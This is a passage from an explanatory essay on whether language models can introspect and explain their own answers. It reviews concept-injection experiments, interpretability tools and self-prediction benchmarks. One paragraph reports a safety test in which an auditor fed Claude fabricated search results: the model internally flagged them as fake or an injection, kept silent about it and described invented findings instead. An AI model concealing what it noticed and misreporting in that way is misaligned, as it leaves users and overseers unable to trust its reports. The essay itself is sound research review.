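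Each layer can read only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens, as the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*. In a network of 100 layers, layer 20 can't use anything that layer 80 computed for earlier tokens. Layer 80 can use it, but only 20 layers remain to process it further. Developers accept this restriction because it lets them train the network on all the tokens of a text in parallel. When a model reports on its own processing, information from later layers can therefore reach earlier layers only if the model has written it down. The network never stores its final probabilities, because it computes them after the last layer has stored its results for later tokens.

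If the software has deleted the cache, it can run the text through the network again and get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. The woman could therefore ask her question a week later and the model would have the same information, as long as neither the text nor the model had changed.

The model then generates its reply one token at a time, and no step searches for the cause of the overview. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes the explanation as a separate computation that may never access whatever caused the answer, and may instead construct a plausible account from the answer alone. Reading the transcript won't show which happened. If the explanation omits a possible cause, the model may have ignored that information or may have used it without mentioning it.

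### What the model can draw on

The text of the conversation is the most dependable source. The model can use it to establish whether the clause arrived, what the woman asked for, and whether the overview addressed it. Anyone with the same text could do this, although users often can't see the developer's instructions. The model can quote the relevant passage so she can check the claim herself.

If the software keeps a model's written reasoning, the model can also use the steps it put into words before answering. For example, it can cite the sentence "This looks like a request for legal advice, so I should stay general" as evidence of caution. Written reasoning is the closest thing a language model has to Meta-AQUA's trace. Meta-AQUA's designers built the program so that the recorded steps produced the result, but a language model's written steps may or may not have determined its answer.

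Stored activations can contain things that the model never wrote. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, they found activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" as possible final words. The plan also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. When they injected activity for a different final word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Stored activations could in principle support a true report that the model chose an earlier word to prepare for the rhyme, which someone with just the finished couplet could only guess.

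A language model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, store its lasting habits, such as answering questions about long documents with an overview. The model has no list of these habits to consult, but they affect everything it writes, including its statements about itself. It could test for a habit by answering a few similar questions and checking whether it produces more overviews. The results can support the claim that the model has the habit, but cannot by themselves show that the habit caused a particular answer.

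A language model can treat the common failings described in its training text about AI systems as hypotheses about itself, but much of that text is about other models or imaginary ones. Anthropic researcher Josh Batson says in Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?* that Claude's representation of itself draws on science fiction about robots and on news articles about ChatGPT and other language models.

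### What is normally out of reach

Other facts about an answer never enter the text or the activations, or have gone by the time the user complains.

| Out of reach | What the model has to go on | Who or what might have the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The weights as an object | Their effects on its own output | A developer with tools for analysing the network |
| Chance in sampling | The tokens that the software selected | A log of the settings and probabilities |
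| Separate filters | The text that remains after filtering | The filter's log |
| Routing between models | Earlier replies, often with no sign of which model wrote them | The service's log |
| Documents cut before they arrived | The part that arrived, and perhaps an abrupt ending | The original file |
| Discarded reasoning | The finished answer | The service's log, if it keeps the reasoning |

When chance determines an answer, it leaves little evidence for the model to find. Suppose the model gave a 60% probability to a token that would begin an overview and 40% to one that would begin a quotation from the clause, and the software drew the first. If asked why it gave an overview, the model will probably offer a reason for preferring overviews, although another draw could have produced the answer the woman wanted. Earlier layers may retain some trace of how close the probabilities were, but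 they can't contain the draw, which took place outside the network.

The temperature setting is also outside the network. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) repeats the temperature test of Comșa and Shanahan with more prompts and settings. When the prompt asked for a crazy sentence, models often reported a high temperature even when it was low. They also judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged another model's, so they showed no sign of privileged access to it.

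Some services remove the reasoning from earlier turns before they send the model the next question. When the network processes its old answer again without that reasoning, it computes different activations for the answer. The model then has to explain the answer without the reasoning or the original activations.

Developers can make several of these facts available to the model by putting them into the conversation. A note such as "only the first 40 pages fitted" would let the model report a cut it could not otherwise detect. Developers could add similar notes when a filter replaces a paragraph or the model changes halfway through.

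### Sarkar's case against self-explanation

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the text a model produces when asked to explain itself is not an explanation in the usual technical sense. He contrasts it with a "mechanismal" explanation, which represents something about how a system really works. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier output, the model runs again and composes a likely response one token at a time. A mechanismal explanation would refer to the training data, parameters or activations involved in producing the earlier output. If the model cannot access these during the new run, its response cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls such responses *exoplanations* because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain.

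He thinks that asking for the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, but that the explanation still isn't based on the mechanism that produced the answer.

Sarkar's main worry is misplaced confidence. He recalls the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. He thinks exoplanations can still help people evaluate an answer, for instance by setting out arguments for and against it. But he recommends that the interface warn users that exoplanations don't describe how the model arrived at the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites his argument to support the claim that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs.

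The argument is valid, but its "if" covers three different things: training data, parameters and activations. The model cannot look up its training data, and it computes with its parameters but cannot read them. Activations are different because attention passes information derived from them to later tokens. E comes from another run of the model, but that run takes stored results from the earlier one as part of its input.

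Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether such stored results can affect a self-report. They used concept injection, which means adding the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations, on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the opening turns of a conversation. Then they stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They had fixed the words of the opening turns in advance, so any effect on the reply had to come through the cache.

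When the prompt gave no further background, injection barely changed the probability of "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. So an explanation can depend on earlier activations, and Sarkar's "cannot" is too strong if it covers those activations.

This is still far from an explanation. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) points out that the effects of an injection may persist without the model recognising that they come from an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The model also did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as a change to its weights, which suggests that it could not tell what the experimenters had done.

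### How Claude added 36 and 59

A model's explanation can also ignore relevant information in its activations. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They built a more readable substitute for part of the network, with units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which units influenced which others. They tested such findings by suppressing or replacing the corresponding activity in the original network.

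"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model it studied used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a rough sum near 92. The other used a unit that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gave the exact last digit, 5. Together these gave 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. They traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same two paths as before.

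The reply is right that the model combined a 6 with a 9. But nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying the 1, and the reply leaves out the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two different kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its method of adding emerged as training adjusted the weights. Nothing in training would have forced the explanation to match the method.

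This would have mattered if the answer had been wrong. Suppose the rough estimate had come out too low and the model had answered 85. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets the same answer, so a model with the same textbook theory might well have attributed the error to a forgotten carry. That diagnosis would sound convincing, but the model never performs that step.

The evidence for the circuits is fairly good. The unit for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal citation, where it had to combine a volume number ending in 6 with a founding date. Replacing it with the unit for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as the researchers expected. However, their diagrams simplify the network considerably, and they estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case shows that a capable model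 can misdescribe its own method, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Jack Lindsey told Scientific American that perhaps humans don't know how they do mental arithmetic either.

### Which contents a model can put into words

The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) partly answers which internal states a model can report, for several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. It borrows the idea of a workspace from a theory in neuroscience. On this theory, most brain processes run separately and unconsciously, but a small selection of information becomes available to many of them at once, and people can report that information.

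To find the corresponding contents in a language model, the researchers looked for activation patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ for the activations at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t would change h_final,t′. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts to get J_ℓ, because a pattern's effect in a single text may be particular to that text. Applying J_ℓ to the activations, then converting the result to word scores as the network normally does with its final activations, produces a ranked list of words. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, and the part of the activations it picks out the *J-space*.

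Researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they swapped the "Soccer" pattern for the "Rugby" pattern, the model named rugby. In a broader version of this test, they split the full activation pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on 5%.

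Another experiment separates using information from being able to report it. When the model continued passages with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear. The model answered "46" for one passage, and the same change shifted its answer to "65". The results were similar across 11 passages.

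So the model can put some of its routine processing into words when a task requires it, but it may not be able to describe its method of addition. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49. A model might be able to report these intermediate results without being able to say how it performed each addition. Neither Anthropic paper tests this directly.

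The timing of a question may matter too. In one test, researchers gave the model a passage about past events. The word "past" appeared in the lens if they first asked when the events took place, but not if they first asked the model to predict the next word, even though it used the right tense. A user who complains about an answer asks her question after the network has processed the preceding text. Her question can affect what the model retrieves from the cache, but it can't change what the network computed while writing the answer.

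A model may also leave information in its J-space unsaid. In one safety test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read them. Its reply didn't mention the results and described invented research findings instead. A user would have seen only that the model had ignored her search results. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, claims that Claude will tell you what is in its J-space if you ask what it is thinking about. The experiments support the weaker claim that the reports Claude does make draw mostly on the J-space.

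In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities to the human workspace, but also discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests. The most important limitation for self-diagnosis, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, is that the lens gives a list of single words and does not show how the model relates them. If "lawyer", "risk" and "overview" all appeared while the assistant was answering the question about the contract, they would suggest that it had been too cautious, but would not establish that caution produced the overview. The model could still get that connection wrong when it put the words into a sentence.

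## Whether a language model can detect and name its own internal states

A conversation alone can't show whether a model is reporting its activations or making up a plausible account, because both would produce the same sort of sentence. To tell them apart, researchers need to know something about the activations beforehand. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this by putting a concept into the activations of nine Claude models, then asked the models whether they noticed. Most later work repeats, explains or disputes the results.

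### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria. *Accuracy* means that the description is true. *Grounding* means that the description depends causally on the state. *Internality* means that the state influences the description inside the network, not through words the model has already written. If researchers push a model towards the concept of bread, it might write three sentences about bread and then conclude that it is preoccupied with bread, but anyone who read those sentences could conclude the same. Gemini's judgement of its own temperature fails the internality criterion because Gemini inferred it from the sentence it had written about elephants.

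The fourth criterion, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate units that make a model say "love" and ask it what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because the stimulation has made that the most likely word. The sentence is true and depends on the stimulation, but the model registered nothing about its own state before producing the word. Lindsey requires the model to represent something like "a thought about love", not only love. A yes-or-no question helps because making the word "love" more likely does not by itself make "yes" a more likely answer to a question about unexpected thoughts. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the representation itself.

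### How concept injection works

To get the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply. The same request with other words gave an average, and subtracting it removed whatever the requests had in common. In symbols:

v_bread = a_bread − (average of a_w over other words w)

h′ = h + α · v_bread

Here a is the recorded activations, h is the activations at the same layer in a new conversation, and α is the injection strength. Real models compute thousands of numbers per token at each layer, but this example uses three. If the activations for bread are (5, 2, 1) and the average is (1, 2, 3), the difference is (4, 0, −2). At strength 2, the researcher adds (8, 0, −4) to h, and the later layers process the result as usual.

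In the main experiment, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The last condition is meant to ensure that the detection is internal, because a model that has already written "bread" can infer from its own text that a thought about bread was injected.

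Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Other Claude models succeeded less often. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one. The models therefore missed most injections, but they were right that something had happened when they reported one.

Models usually missed weak injections. Strong injections caused a different failure, in which the concept dominated the reply. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes the concept affected a reply even when the model denied any injection. After an injection of "ocean", one model reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

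Even the successful replies contained details that nobody could check. After an injection of the concept "constellations", Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly" in its processing. The experiment supports the claim that the model detected the injection and named the concept, but the other details may be confabulation.

The wording of the question mattered too. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies hinted at the injected concept. A puzzled user is more likely to ask a question like this than to explain concept injection first.

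### "Did I mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. The model reads a sentence, and the user asks what word comes to mind. The researcher fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own answer. The user then asks whether the model meant to say that or it was an accident. Opus 4.1 typically replies, correctly, that it was an accident.

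The model could judge whether it had meant to say "bread" in two ways. It could reread the sentence and decide that "bread" would be an odd response, as anyone with the transcript could. Or it could use the activations it stored while reading the sentence, which contain information about what it was going to say. To find out which, Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations for the sentence that came before the word. The transcript stayed the same, but the model now often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it.

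Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting the right word after the filled-in reply. The model's answer therefore depended on whether its earlier activations matched the word. Injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network and had no effect at the layer that had worked best in the main experiment. Lindsey concludes that models probably have several narrow mechanisms of this kind rather than one general faculty.

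This matters for self-diagnosis because some poor answers contain text the model did not choose, such as a paragraph inserted by a filter to replace the original. If the woman with the contract asked the assistant whether it had meant to give her an overview, its stored activations could help it answer with information she could not get herself.

However, the experiment also shows that the check can go wrong. The model had not chosen "bread" in either condition, but Lindsey misled it by planting evidence that it had. The model may also be checking only whether the word fits what it was representing at the time, rather than whether it intended the word. That check could detect text that someone else inserted, but it would not reveal why the model planned its own answer.

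### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a similar test on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and got a different result.

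They measured *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Without an injection, the score for "yes" was 3.96 lower than the score for "no". They counted an injection as detected if it reduced this gap, and by that measure the model reached 97.3% accuracy at the best setting. But this apparent ability to detect injections was only a general shift towards "yes", because the same injections had almost the same effect on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At that setting, the score for "yes" rose relative to "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two effects had a correlation of .999.

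This kind of shift may not show up in a model's answers. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, a gap of 3.96 gives "yes" a probability of about 2%, and a shift of 3.19 raises it to about 32%. But if the model is more confident in "no" and the gap is 12, the same shift leaves the probability of "yes" below 0.1%. Control questions with very obvious answers could therefore hide a general shift. *Introspection or entropy?*, which covers 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), attributes the shifts to how confident the model was in its "yes" or "no" beforehand, and recommends comparing logits instead of answer rates. Lindsey compared answer rates, so a general shift could explain part of the Claude result.

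A push towards "yes" cannot explain everything that injected models do. Hahami and colleagues also gave Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which it was. Llama was right up to 88% of the time, where chance is 10%. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. A push towards "yes" would not help with either task. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came in later layers. The researchers think this is partly because too few layers were left to use the signal.

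### Detection without identification

Lindsey's success rate combines detecting an injection with naming the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald measured the two separately, using 821 concepts and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama on 31.7%, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. But neither model named the right concept on more than 14% of trials at any layer.

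Qwen gave 4,733 wrong names, and 74.8% of them were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common words for pleasant, concrete things, regardless of which concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly detected the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

Two further experiments on Qwen suggest how it arrived at the correct names. In one, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, before the reply began. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the middle or later layers. In the other, they recorded when the guesses appeared, and found that wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen seems to first detect that something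 is odd, then guess "apple" unless the continuing injection pushes the right word into its reply first. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people use a plausible story to fill in what introspection does not supply.

Even detection depended heavily on the layer and the prompt in these experiments. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, 29% of the time an injection led it to report feeling as though it had hands, and on 16.3% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it gave any of these other answers at that setting, so there is probably a real effect, but the raw detection rate exaggerates it.

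Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about the concept in the smaller Qwen model they studied. They injected one of nine concepts, as in their detection test, and asked the model to choose it from a numbered list. They read its choice from a layer near the end of the network. This choice was correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, where perfect identification would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

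They shuffled the list, so a mere tendency to say the injected word could not have produced this result. But the highest figure came from a prompt under which the model could not detect injections at all. Information about a concept can therefore remain in the activations and affect a choice without the model reporting that anything happened. In such a case, a model might pick the right cause of an error from a list but give no answer when asked what went wrong.

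### Disturbed activations or a strange prompt

Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access and *second-order computation*, which means that the model must produce its report from representations of its other states. They applied these conditions to two kinds of experiment.

Ji-An and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of good and bad actions. They had scored each description using the model's own activations and sorted the descriptions into two groups by score. After seeing some labelled examples, the model had to say which group a new description belonged to. Models did well at this, which suggested that they could read their own activations.

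Singh and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that the original task did not require privileged access because anyone with the descriptions and the examples could have done it. They trained basic classifiers on the network's first representation of the words, before any layer had processed them, and the classifiers predicted groups of this kind at least as well as the model did. When they created groups that depended on the activations but not on the meaning of the descriptions, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always choosing the larger group.

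Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same with and without the injection. However, the statements "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they made no injection and instead began the prompt with many lines telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injected thought on 10.9% of real injections, 48.5% of gaslight trials, and no ordinary trials.

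That comparison is a little unfair, since a prompt telling the model it can't stop thinking about sushi has arguably planted a thought. A fairer test adds "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. In one version of this test, Llama 3.1 70B classified 40.2% of real injections as injections and 37.6% as prompt manipulation. None of the models that had passed the original test reliably distinguished injections from prompt manipulation.

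This is good evidence that success in the original experiment can come from a general sensitivity to irregularity, but it is less clear that the same is true of Claude. Singh and colleagues used the layer at which each model detected injections best, which was always one of the first few, where the activations still closely reflect the words. An injection there may be hard to tell from strange text. Lindsey's best layer was much later. In another of Lindsey's experiments, all the Claude models performed well above chance when they had to copy a sentence exactly and also name a concept injected into it. But no one asked them to say whether an irregularity came from the text or the injection.

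Singh and colleagues add that even a model that passed their three-way test might lack second-order computation, because a simple detector could have learned the difference. For self-diagnosis, passing the test matters more than whether the computation is second-order, because the remedy depends on the cause. A user can rewrite a prompt that is confusing the model, but a fault inside the network is for the developer to fix. A report that something is unusual doesn't show which of these is needed.

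### How one model detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of the network that detect injected concepts, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They found a two-stage process. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of units called *evidence carriers* each respond to a disturbance in a particular direction. Some are specific, such as one for geological terms that becomes active when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections or informal changes of subject. In later layers, units called *gates* promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has disturbed the network. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, and the model can then answer "yes".

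To test this, the researchers injected concepts but reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The researchers also started the model's reply for it with a statement that it had detected a thought, then measured how often it named the concept. Resetting the gates lowered this rate much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming must therefore rely largely on other parts of the network, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

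The mechanism is more than a single direction in the activations that leads to "yes". For 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts that the researchers tried, the model reported a thought both when they injected concept A minus concept B and when they injected B minus A. A single direction could not produce both reports, because one injection would push the model towards "yes" and the other away from it.

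Macar and colleagues also traced the ability to a stage of training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The researchers also compared publicly released versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from each stage of its training. Learning to imitate good answers did not teach OLMo to tell trials with an injected thought from those without one. It could do so only after it was trained to prefer the better of two answers. Training on answer pairs from any of several subjects produced the ability, so it seems to be a by-product. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to detect injections.

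The gates and carriers form an elaborate anomaly detector. The detector satisfies grounding and internality, and it would be useful in a program that had to report disturbances to its own processing. But it resembles the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, and nothing in the circuit shows that the model represents the state as its own.

### Trained denials

Training assistants to refuse some requests may also teach them to deny having thoughts or internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, its detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lindsey tested unreleased versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Some detected injections better than the released versions did, though some also gave many false alarms.

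Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of suppression inside the network. When they converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% in some layers near the end, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. Such suppression may explain why detection rose to 39.9% when their prompt included the document about how models can access their earlier states, perhaps because the document made a "yes" seem more acceptable. They did not test whether training had caused the suppression.

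Qwen did at least as well when the researchers replaced the document with meaningless filler text and asked whether any concept seemed "particularly salient". The document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

Differences in method may also explain some of the conflicting results on the same model. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured 55% accuracy with no document and 79–94% with any of their documents, including one about gardening. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials with injections and no false alarms in 80 without. Its author tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's training methods, but tried only layers 70, 84, 90 and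 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their best result on this model at layer 30 and their worst, 4.3%, at layer 70. The choice of layers probably explains much of the disagreement, though even a 4.3% rate would have produced about 17 detections in 400 trials.

Trained denials make the results harder to interpret. They can hide a model's ability to detect injected thoughts, so a low detection rate is weak evidence that the model lacks this ability. They also make false alarms easy to avoid, because a model that always denies having injected thoughts will never report one by mistake. The perfect record on control trials is therefore impressive only in combination with the detections, which may come from any disturbance strong enough to override the trained denial.

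In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research. He repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined how accurate reports relate to denials of mental states, and tested how much he could explain without assuming introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. He considers the question open because the most promising models belong to companies that don't let outsiders inject anything into them. He thinks it is now up to researchers inside those companies to show that their models are different. That seems a fair reading of the evidence on open-weight models, and the Claude results do need the stricter controls that others have since developed.

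### From an injected concept to an ordinary answer

Passing all of these controls would not show that Claude could explain an ordinary poor answer. Suppose the assistant gave the woman an overview of her contract because its training had made it too cautious. Its activations would then be normal for a question about a contract, so a mechanism that responds to departures from the normal pattern would have nothing to detect. Such a mechanism is better suited to detecting disturbances, such as a developer's attempt to steer the model or text that someone else has inserted into its reply.

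Naming an active concept such as "risk" would not be enough either, because it would not show that the concept had led to the overview. The words in the Jacobian lens have the same limitation. In these experiments, the researchers know what the injection changed because they can run the same prompt without it. The model does not have that comparison, and the researchers asked it only whether a concept was there, not what the concept had done to an answer.

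A developer could still use a model's stored activations to have an assistant flag passages that it doesn't recognise as its own. This would help less with a bad habit, because the habit is part of the model's normal behaviour.

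## Whether a model can describe its own habits and the limits of its knowledge

Many self-diagnoses depend on a claim about more than one answer. If the assistant tells the woman with the contract that it gave an overview because it usually does so with long documents, it is describing a habit across many conversations, but it has access to only the current one. If it says that it doesn't know this branch of law, it is describing a gap that would affect other questions too. Researchers mostly test such claims by asking the model for predictions, because a model that knows its habits and limits should be able to say what it will do and which questions it will get wrong.

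### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, also tested for privileged access, by asking a model to predict properties of its own answers. They first recorded the model's answers to ordinary prompts. For example, it might continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, they asked the model to suppose it had received this prompt and to name the second character of its output, which would be "u". They asked for a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore "suppose" and simply continue the text. They also asked whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to reply without written reasoning.

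Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on other sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

An outsider could also learn a lot about a model from 30,000 examples, so the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If A is the first model and B is the second, the measure of privileged access is

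A's lead = (A's accuracy about A) − (B's accuracy about A)

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. Too few examples didn't seem to explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy on Llama either, since that accuracy levelled off at 35.2% with more examples.

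The predictions also changed when the model did. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its answers to other prompts. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new ones. Memorised facts about its earlier behaviour would not have produced this shift.

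Binder and colleagues suggest that A predicts its answer by simulating it. The network starts to compute "Fuji" as usual, then finds the second character. Only A can run A's network, so simulation would give it privileged access. Singh and colleagues object that this still isn't introspection in their strong sense, because a model can simulate its answer without representing any of its states as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* likewise attributes such results to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and finds no sign in them that the model is aware of how it processes a prompt.

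Simulation falls short for self-diagnosis because it yields the answer without the reason for it. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, a developer can get the same information by giving the model the prompt. Simulation would also explain where their method failed. Models could not beat the guessing strategy when they had to predict the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character, presumably because the network can't simulate a long text before it writes the first word. The same limit would probably apply to an overview of a contract, which is also a long text.

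One of the failures Binder and colleagues report involves a habit users often complain about, changing an answer when the user asks, "Are you sure?" They trained models to predict when they would do this. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. On this evidence, a model can learn from examples when it will change its answer, but another model can learn this just as well.

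### A rival that is nearly the same model

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and much else, so GPT-4o may predict Llama badly just because it is a different sort of model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore looked for rivals that were nearly identical to the model in question. They chose grammar as their subject because researchers can measure a model's preference between two sentences directly. For a pair such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", the direct preference is

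ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. They then asked the model which sentence was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible replies, and calculated

ΔMeta = log P("1") − log P("2")

averaged over both orders of presentation. If a model answers by consulting its own preferences, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows the ΔDirect of a near twin.

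The researchers tested 21 open models, including versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The models were usually right about the grammar by either measure. However, the two measures correlated only weakly, never above .25 even within a single model. Models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, but they predicted themselves no better than expected from similarity alone. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. It included nonsense texts with no right answer, where models had more room to differ.

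So a model may judge a sentence correctly without drawing on the preferences that guide its own writing. Similarly, Claude had apparently learned its method for adding 36 and 59 separately from the explanation it gave.

Song and colleagues disagree with Binder and colleagues less than it appears, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. It is still unclear whether a fine-tuned model would predict itself better than a nearly identical model with the same training could predict it. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better than the ones they tested.

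### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* tests newer models without fine-tuning them. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. In the first, a model predicts a specified word among the first ten of its reply before writing the reply. In the second, it predicts which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it first reasoned in writing. In the third, it is given one of its own replies and has to pick which of five similar questions produced it. In the fourth, it writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

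The ten models it lists scored between 38% and 60% on predicting words and between 36% and 61% on identifying the question. All of them scored above 90% on the clues, so that task hardly separates them. Overall, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

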